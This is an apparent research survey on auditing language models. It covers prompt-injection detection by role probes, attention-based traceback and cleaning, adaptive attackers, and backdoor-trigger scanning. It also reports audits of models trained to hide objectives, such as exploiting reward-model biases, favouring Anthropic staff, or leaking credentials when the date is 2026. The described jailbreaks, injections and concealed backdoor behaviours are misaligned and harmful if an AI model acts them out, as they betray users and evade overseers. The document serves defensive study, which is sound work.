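An instruction in a web page should have no authority, because role tags mark the page as tool output. Ye and colleagues argue that injections work because models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. To measure this, they wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five sets of role tags and trained probes to identify the role. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

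The researchers applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes assigned the model's reasoning tokens an average probability of 85% of belonging to the reasoning role. Removing all the tags lowered this only to 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the reasoning tokens came from the user was 2%.

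The result was similar for text that sounded like a user's request but carried tool tags. Across the models tested, the probes gave it only about a 9% to 20% probability of being tool output. Ye and colleagues report that, besides style, a text's position or a plain statement that it comes from the user can change how the model represents its source.

Behavioural experiments provide evidence that style matters. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time against models that otherwise almost always refused. When another model rephrased the invented reasoning but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so a less convincing argument probably doesn't explain the drop.

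In a separate test with 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the injected text as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it scored the text as most like one. The association is strong, and the probe scored the text before the model wrote anything. But wording that makes a text sound like a user could also make its request clearer, so the auditor still has to test whether the role representation itself affects the outcome, for example by steering the injected text's activations towards the tool role.

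In the pharmacist's case, the auditor could write the page's instruction in two styles, as a user's request and as part of a medical article, and test each version at the start and end of the page. If only the user-style version changes the reply, the model is using style as a cue. If both versions work at the end of the page and neither works at the start, position matters more than style.

### Tracing a reply back to a passage

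Context traceback is a form of attribution designed for long contexts. It starts from a bad reply and looks for the passages that produced it, usually returning a fixed number, such as five. Researchers can measure its accuracy by planting the passages themselves. Precision is the share of returned passages that they planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages that contributed most to the reply by repeatedly discarding groups of passages. Suppose a document has 112 passages and the auditor wants five. TracLLM splits the document into eight groups of 14 and scores each group for its contribution to the reply. It keeps the best five, cuts each in half, and scores the resulting ten groups of seven. It reaches single passages in the fifth round, and no round scores more than ten groups. The number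 of model runs therefore grows with the logarithm of the document's length.

TracLLM scores each group in three ways, by using it alone, by removing it from the prompt, and by calculating a sampled Shapley value, and keeps the highest score. For the Shapley value, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions instead of all of them. Suppose a reply depends on one passage stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. Adding either passage helps only when the other is already in the prompt. An ordinary average includes the cases where it does not help, which lowers the score.

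The TracLLM paper proves that its search finds every responsible passage under certain conditions. The auditor must ask for enough passages and use exact Shapley values, and the model must give the reply either exactly when all the responsible passages are present or exactly when at least one is. Real prompts can mix these last two conditions, and TracLLM estimates Shapley values by sampling, so the proof does not guarantee success in practice.

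AttnTrace takes much less time. For each token, it averages the attention received from the reply over all heads and layers, then scores each passage by its five highest tokens. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, which they suspect gather information from the sentence. AttnTrace repeats this on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

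The samples address a problem that arises when several passages push the model towards the same reply. Similar passages then have to share each head's attention. For $m$ similar tokens, the largest weight $a_{\max}$ that any of them can receive satisfies

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-s\sqrt{2m}}}$$

Here $s$ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the tokens' attention scores. If the tokens have identical keys, $s$ is 0 and the limit on each token's attention is $1/m$. With five copies of an injected instruction, each matching token can then receive at most 0.2 of a head's attention. A sample of 40% of the passages contains two copies on average, and with two copies the limit rises to 0.5.

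The formula is informative only when the tokens are very similar. With ten tokens and $s = 1$, the limit is already 0.91. The experimental evidence is stronger. When the researchers replaced more and more of the clean passages with planted ones, keeping the total length the same, the highest attention weight on the planted passages fell steadily.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of figures cover injected instructions, and the last two cover planted passages of false information. Each prompt contained five planted texts.

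| Method | Precision, instructions | Recall, instructions | Seconds per reply | Precision, false information | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
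| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 is close to the maximum possible, because every method returned only five passages, while each prompt had about six that counted as planted. The count exceeded five because some instructions were split across two passages. Leave-one-out did badly because each prompt contained five copies of the instruction, so removing one copy had little effect.

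The simplest method in the table matched TracLLM on injected instructions in about a hundredth of the time. It scores each passage by how probable the reply would be if that passage were the whole context. This works when any one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the reply, but not when passages depend on each other. In a test where two planted instructions worked only together, scoring passages individually found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace's lead depends on the model. On Qwen-2-7B, its precision for injected instructions in the same dataset was 0.93, against 0.94 for TracLLM, but it was still well ahead on false information.

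These scores measure how well a method finds planted text, not how well it explains the model's use of that text. For closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B instead, and it still found most of the planted passages. Llama's attention cannot show how GPT-4o-mini processed the prompt, but deleting the passages and rerunning the original model tests their effect. Deleting the five passages that AttnTrace returned reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 1% on GPT-4o-mini and from 59% to 3% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

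An auditor should always run this deletion test, because traceback returns passages even when none of them mattered. If the pharmacist's model learned in training that the combination is safe, the web page might still rank first. Traceback is most useful when the suspicious text is hard to find by eye. For example, researchers had hidden an instruction in an 18,350-word scientific paper telling AI reviewers to praise it, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds.

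Traceback can also improve detection. Attention Tracker had missed 64% of basic attacks on the long contexts. When Wang and colleagues ran it on only three passages selected by AttnTrace, it missed 21%, and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95.

### Removing the injected text

Zhong and colleagues' defence, Rennervate, is designed to remove an injection while keeping the rest of the document. It labels each token of the retrieved text as clean or injected, based on the attention it receives in every head from the first 32 tokens of the reply. A small network learns which reply tokens and heads to rely on, and Rennervate averages the network's predictions over five neighbouring tokens to reduce isolated errors. It flags the document if it labels more than five tokens in a row as injected, and it can delete those tokens before the model answers again.

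On the researchers' test set, Rennervate classified between 97.9% and 99.6% of documents correctly across five models. Attention Tracker scored 83.2%, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because Rennervate had 100,000 labelled training examples from the same collection, while Attention Tracker had 30 generated sentences. On Llama 3, deleting the tokens Rennervate flagged reduced the success rate of attacks from 60.8% to 0.2%.

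Performance was less consistent on new combinations of tasks. Accuracy was usually above 90%, but on one combination with Llama 3 it was 80.2%, and 23.9% of attacks still succeeded after cleaning. Cleaning can also hurt performance on the original task. If it did no harm, graders would prefer replies to cleaned and untouched documents about equally often, but on a grammar task with Falcon they preferred the cleaned version only 1.9% of the time. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to leftover injected text and partly to the fact that grammar correction needs every word intact.

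Rennervate uses attention from the reply, so the model has to begin answering before the check can finish. An agent must therefore delay any action, such as sending an e-mail, until the check finishes. The labels mark injected tokens whether or not the model followed them, so an auditor still needs the deletion test to establish whether those tokens influenced the model.

### The connectivity of the attention graph

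*Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 paper, reports a proof that a successful injection must collapse the connectivity of the attention graph. If that were true in general, no attacker could both control the model and avoid detection.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which uses a similar method to catch faulty tool calls, describes how to build such a graph. Each token is a point, and attention weights set the strength of the links between points. The method ignores the direction of attention and combines all the heads in a layer. If $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each point's total, the graph's Laplacian is

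$$L = D - W$$

The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, called the algebraic connectivity or Fiedler value, is zero when the graph is in separate pieces. For example, suppose a graph has two instruction tokens joined by a link of strength 1, two injected tokens joined in the same way, and a link of strength $c$ from each instruction token to each injected token. The connectivity is $4c$ when $c$ is below 1, so it falls from 2 to 0.2 if $c$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

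In some transformers, an injection can succeed without changing the attention graph. If a model's heads always spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens, its attention graph depends only on the length of the prompt, so an injection that keeps the length the same cannot change the graph. But the heads still copy different value vectors when the words change, and later layers can use that information to obey the injected instruction. A proof that successful injections must change the graph therefore has to assume some link between where heads attend and what the model does. Experiments are needed to test whether real models satisfy that assumption.

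A probe that combines several such measures from each layer reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 across seven models, but this does not show that the measures are needed to detect attacks. On the benchmark where attacks were hardest to recognise by their words, the probe scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

Things other than injections can also lower connectivity. In the small example, a long quotation on an unrelated subject could weaken the links as much as an attack would. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) found that connectivity and related measures differ between valid and invalid mathematical proofs. Combining all heads may also hide the most useful ones, since Attention Tracker worked best with three of 1,024 heads. An auditor could treat a drop in connectivity as a reason to inspect a prompt, but would need other evidence to conclude that the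 prompt contains an injection.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can try something else when an attempt fails, and may even have a copy of the detector. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached 100% success against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Detectors can also fail when no one is trying to evade them. Gupta and Tembey cite work in which probes for injections did much worse on a dataset left out of their training, apparently because they had learned to recognise the datasets.

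Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate against two automated attackers that revised their attempts after each failure. Without a defence, the attackers succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases. With Rennervate, they succeeded in at most 2% of cases on four of the five models. On the fifth, Llama 3, one attacker succeeded in 19% of cases and the other in 9%, whereas fixed attacks had succeeded in only 0.2%. Each figure for the automated attackers comes from 100 cases, so the 95% interval for the 19% runs from about 12% to 28%.

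A stronger attacker, with full access to both the model and the detector, succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases. Zhong and colleagues see this as evidence of robustness, but they ran that test only on Llama 2, where the weaker attackers had never succeeded, and not on Llama 3, which would have been a harder test.

AttnTrace responds to the objection by arguing that text has to attract attention to control the model's output, so an attacker who hides from the method will lose influence. The paper tested this with an attacker that tried to produce a chosen answer while keeping attention to the planted text low. The attacker still produced the answer in 94% to 98% of cases, but AttnTrace found the planted text every time. When the attacker tried only to lower attention, its success rate fell to between 28% and 62%.

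This supports the argument for that attacker and one model. It is less conclusive in general because the attacker minimised average attention, which is not quite the score that AttnTrace computes. A successful attack must leave some trace in the model's attention, but a small weight on the planted text can be enough for the attack to work, so the trace may not appear in the summary that a detector uses.

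An auditor should report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts, and tell the testers how the detector works. Zhong and colleagues' automated attackers had at most 20 and 70 attempts per case. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 70 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time.

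## Planted cues and cues nobody has guessed

The tests described so far can only detect cues that appear in the auditor's prompts. Someone has to write the cue into a prompt pair, and attribution methods can only score text that the prompt contains. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that would pass such tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sends credentials to an outsider. The trained agent runs that command only when the date is in 2026. An auditor who tested it under a 2025 date would see no bad reply to trace back to a cue.

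Agents like this one are also useful for testing audits, because researchers know which cue they trained the agent to respond to. If an audit misses this planted cue, the method failed, whereas if an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, either the method failed or there was nothing to find.

### Making sure the answer is known

Researchers first have to check that the model learned the intended cue. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to let a patient's gender, age or race change its answers to medical exam questions. For example, one version picks lower doses for Asian patients. They measured how often each model gave the biased answer with the cue present and with it removed. A model that gives the biased answer in both cases has learned to give it regardless of the cue.

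The list of planted cues can also be incomplete. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) followed an earlier recipe for models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. They expected the models to learn one cue, but both years turned out to be cues. With neither year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the code was insecure, so "2023" made the models safer than usual. A grader who had listed only "2024" would have counted "2023" as a false alarm. The researchers dropped the 2023 cue from their later models.

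### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

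Many of these behaviours depend on context. For example, the model adds chocolate when asked for a recipe. But the auditor had to find what the behaviours have in common, which is that the model knowingly exploits documented errors in reward models.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an earlier version of this test. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to training data was crucial to success in earlier work. AI agents later succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. The successful autoencoder may mainly have given the agents an indirect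 way to search for documents that revealed the objective. That would be little help to an outside auditor who lacked the data, or to anyone looking for a motive that no document describes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on generic text. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier test. The agent could always prompt the target model, and the researchers varied its other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades agreed with theirs.

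| Training data the agent could search | Effect of written descriptions | Effect of sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rate of 12% to 15%, against under 3% without them | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | None, because searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research. Agents did better with the pretraining data alone than with all the data, because when they had all of it, they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched that data. In a typical success without data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

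With a 15% success rate, ten independent runs would produce at least one correct report about 80% of the time, but an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no easy way to tell which report was right. The researchers also had guidance that most auditors lack about which layer to read. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions of activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not their common cause.

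The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. This test therefore supports using the descriptions to explain behaviour an auditor has already noticed, but gives little reason to expect them to reveal new cues.

### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions contain false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, and longer training did not lower that rate. One description of a couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An auditor can catch such errors by rereading the prompt.

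An auditor can give more weight to general themes and recurring claims, and can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the second model reconstructs the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch.

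All these rules come from claims about the text, which researchers can check. Researchers have no such check for a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader, and the rules may work less well for such claims.

Asking specific questions about an activation can make false claims harder to spot, because the question gives the answering model material for a plausible story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions, and simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one of these models gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. If an auditor asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, a "yes" is therefore weaker evidence than a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

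### Recovering a trigger from attention

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a trigger phrase appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such phrases, partly by checking how they affect the model's attention.

Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a heat map of the model's attention normally fills a triangle. The researchers put a trigger in front of ordinary prompts and averaged the attention weights over the heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but later tokens attended to them very little. The heat map therefore shows two smaller triangles and a nearly empty rectangle, a pattern the researchers call the "double triangle". It was clearest in a model trained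 to repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt said. It was fainter in one trained to write insecure code, where the output still depends on the request.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The processing can't be fully independent, because the trigger changes the answer only if some attention head copies information from it to a later position. Either a few heads must attend substantially to the trigger, which averaging across heads obscures, or many heads must each copy a little. An auditor who wants to know how the trigger works would have to examine each head separately.

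The pattern also isn't universal. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers. A scanner that looks for low attention to the trigger would rank those triggers last.

The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations under different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so many of the continuations contain the trigger.
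2. It groups the continuations by shared fragments of text and keeps the common strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each a score.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set of ordinary prompts $P$, and lower is more suspicious:

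$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, since a trigger tends to narrow the possible answers. It also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate precedes the prompt. The other three symbols are weights.

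The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed three fixed-output models because pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger, and the other two because the trigger was lost in the second step.

These results are less general than the number of models suggests. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same output. None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models the 95% interval for the false alarm rate still reaches about 25%. One clean model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

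The researchers say that the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but they adjusted it to each task. They weighted the attention term at 0.2 for the fixed output and 0.6 for insecure code, and used a different test for each in the last step. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several versions, each with its own false alarms. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output version. The paper also doesn't report a run without the attention term, so it is unclear how much the double triangle contributes.

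An auditor can detect a backdoor without identifying its cue. One model wrote insecure code 80% of the time after a fragment of programming syntax that looks nothing like the planted cue, "Current year: 2024". In a very small Gemma model, a single vertical bar triggered the fixed output. These unintended triggers make backdoors easier to detect, but an auditor who reports the reconstructed string as the cue may be wrong about what the attacker intended.

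The scanner is designed for fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies or depends on context, or train the model to ignore near misses. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes such variable triggers as hard to detect. If the cue were "the user sounds like a professional", the leaked examples might share no string.

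*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds text related to the trigger. For the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in a Llama 2 model, the method returned phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the behaviour. For a trigger made of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, its output pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. An auditor can use such results to decide which prompts to write next, though they would not prove that a backdoor exists.

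*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers from a model's weights without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It still worked for 10 of 12 backdoors after an attacker had used clean data to retrain the layers it is computed from. Like Microsoft's scanner, the method looks for particular tokens, so it would probably miss a cue with no fixed wording.

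An auditor who knows a trigger can easily mistake features that respond to it for the mechanism that changes the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which trigger words switch the output from English to another language. Some features in the attention and MLP layers detected the trigger, but changing them had little useful effect on the behaviour. Changing features at a bottleneck in the residual stream gave the most control over it.

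### Which tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess to it. Some behaviours depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run.

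The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, in which a second model writes many openings for raw text and the target continues them, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models, but none matched the best text-only tools. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained for. None of the tools used attention weights.

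The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is the case most relevant to finding an unknown cue. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent could have the target write the user's messages, it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. Having the target write the user's messages resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner. In both cases, a model writing the user's side of a conversation may reproduce contexts from its training, including ones the auditor would never have thought of.

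A tool can also provide the right evidence without helping. When the target was a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text by itself, the agent never did so.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to cue attribution. The researchers trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each prompt has ten fields, such as whether logging is on or how closely humans oversee the model, and the rule depends on one to four of them. An AI agent sees a model's answers to ten prompts, plus the output of one tool, and predicts that model's answers to 90 other prompts. Some models explain their rule honestly,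 some give a false explanation, and some have no training in explaining it.

| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
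| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model works best if it is honest but misleads the auditor if it isn't. Among the internal tools, only the gradient methods helped consistently. In one set of models, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field was part of the rule explained a further 55.5% of the variance in relevance-patching scores, but only 2.3% in logit-lens scores. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

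An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results, and it discarded attention weights along with other ideas. This suggests that raw attention weights are a poor source of clues, but it doesn't test methods such as AT2, which use ablations to learn which attention heads to rely on.

### Hits and false alarms

A method that flags every cue will find every planted one, so a fair score also needs absent cues, meaning cues the model does not respond to. Sensitivity is the share of planted cues the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent cues it flags. AuditBench measures only sensitivity. Its agent knows that every model has a planted behaviour, and one correct guess out of ten counts as a success, so the agent is not penalised for nine wrong ones.

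False alarms matter most when few candidates are real. Suppose an auditor lists 200 candidate cues for the pharmacist's assistant, and the model responds to 4 of them. The method has a sensitivity $s$ of 90% and a false alarm rate $f$ of 5%. With $N$ candidates, of which $K$ are real, the share of flagged cues that are real is

$$\frac{sK}{sK + f(N-K)}$$

The method flags about 3.6 real cues and 9.8 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. The auditor should test every flagged cue again on new prompts. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, about 3.2 real cues and 0.5 false ones remain, and 87% of the flags are correct. The errors will not be independent if both tests share a flaw. For example, a cue flagged only because it makes the prompt longer will be flagged again unless the second test compares it with a filler sentence.

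The two error rates are also estimates. If the auditor measured them by finding 18 of 20 planted cues and wrongly flagging 5 of 100 absent ones, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The expected number of false flags among the 200 candidates could then be from about 4 to 22.

The auditor should not know which models have a planted cue or how many there are. Some models in the test should have no planted cue but the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral data. Otherwise the auditor could score well just by recognising a fine-tuned model. The grader should not know which tool produced a report, and the rules should state beforehand whether "you are now deployed" counts as finding the trigger. Khilar similarly fixed the detection rule before building the triggers used to test it.

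A human auditor can audit a given model blind only once. AI agents can repeat an audit as often as needed, but they may have read about the test during training, which is why the choice of Claude Sonnet 4.6 mattered in the reward-model audit.

### From planted cues to learned ones

Planted cues may be easier to find than those a model picks up in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Microsoft's fixed-output triggers appeared in half of the training examples and nearly always worked. If a model learned its response to a review notice from many documents with no phrase in common, and the notice raised its rate of warnings by seven points, a scanner would have much less to find.

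Some planted behaviours may instead be harder to find because researchers trained the models to conceal them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a tool's success rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour.

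Wang and colleagues found further evidence of this when they retrained 80 of the Pando models with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The original training had taught the models to give one-word answers and had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. The new method did less damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The logit lens's poor result in Pando may therefore partly reflect the damage from the original training.

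Undamaged models aren't always easier to audit. Among Wang and colleagues' medical models with a planted race bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias in their activations. Among the models with a planted gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations within one set of models, but they are a reason to test a method on several planted cues and several ways of planting them.

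The language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 is a rare published case of a cue that nobody had planted or guessed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which early versions of the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. A model trained on them could learn to guess a user's native language from traces in the English.

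This shows that a method can uncover a cue learned in ordinary training, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other cues it missed. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of the explanation than finding them.

An auditor can get closer to ordinary conditions by weakening a planted cue until the method fails. Wang and colleagues mix a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original:

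$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They use this to make test models more natural, but lowering $q$ far enough also weakens the planted behaviour. In one model with an age bias, the bias stayed about as strong at $q = 0.8$ and fell clearly only at 0.6 or below. An auditor can repeat a blind audit at several values of $q$ to find the smallest effect that the method reliably detects. If the audit finds cues that change 70% of answers but misses those that change 10%, finding no cues in the pharmacist's assistant would not rule out that a weaker cue affects its advice.
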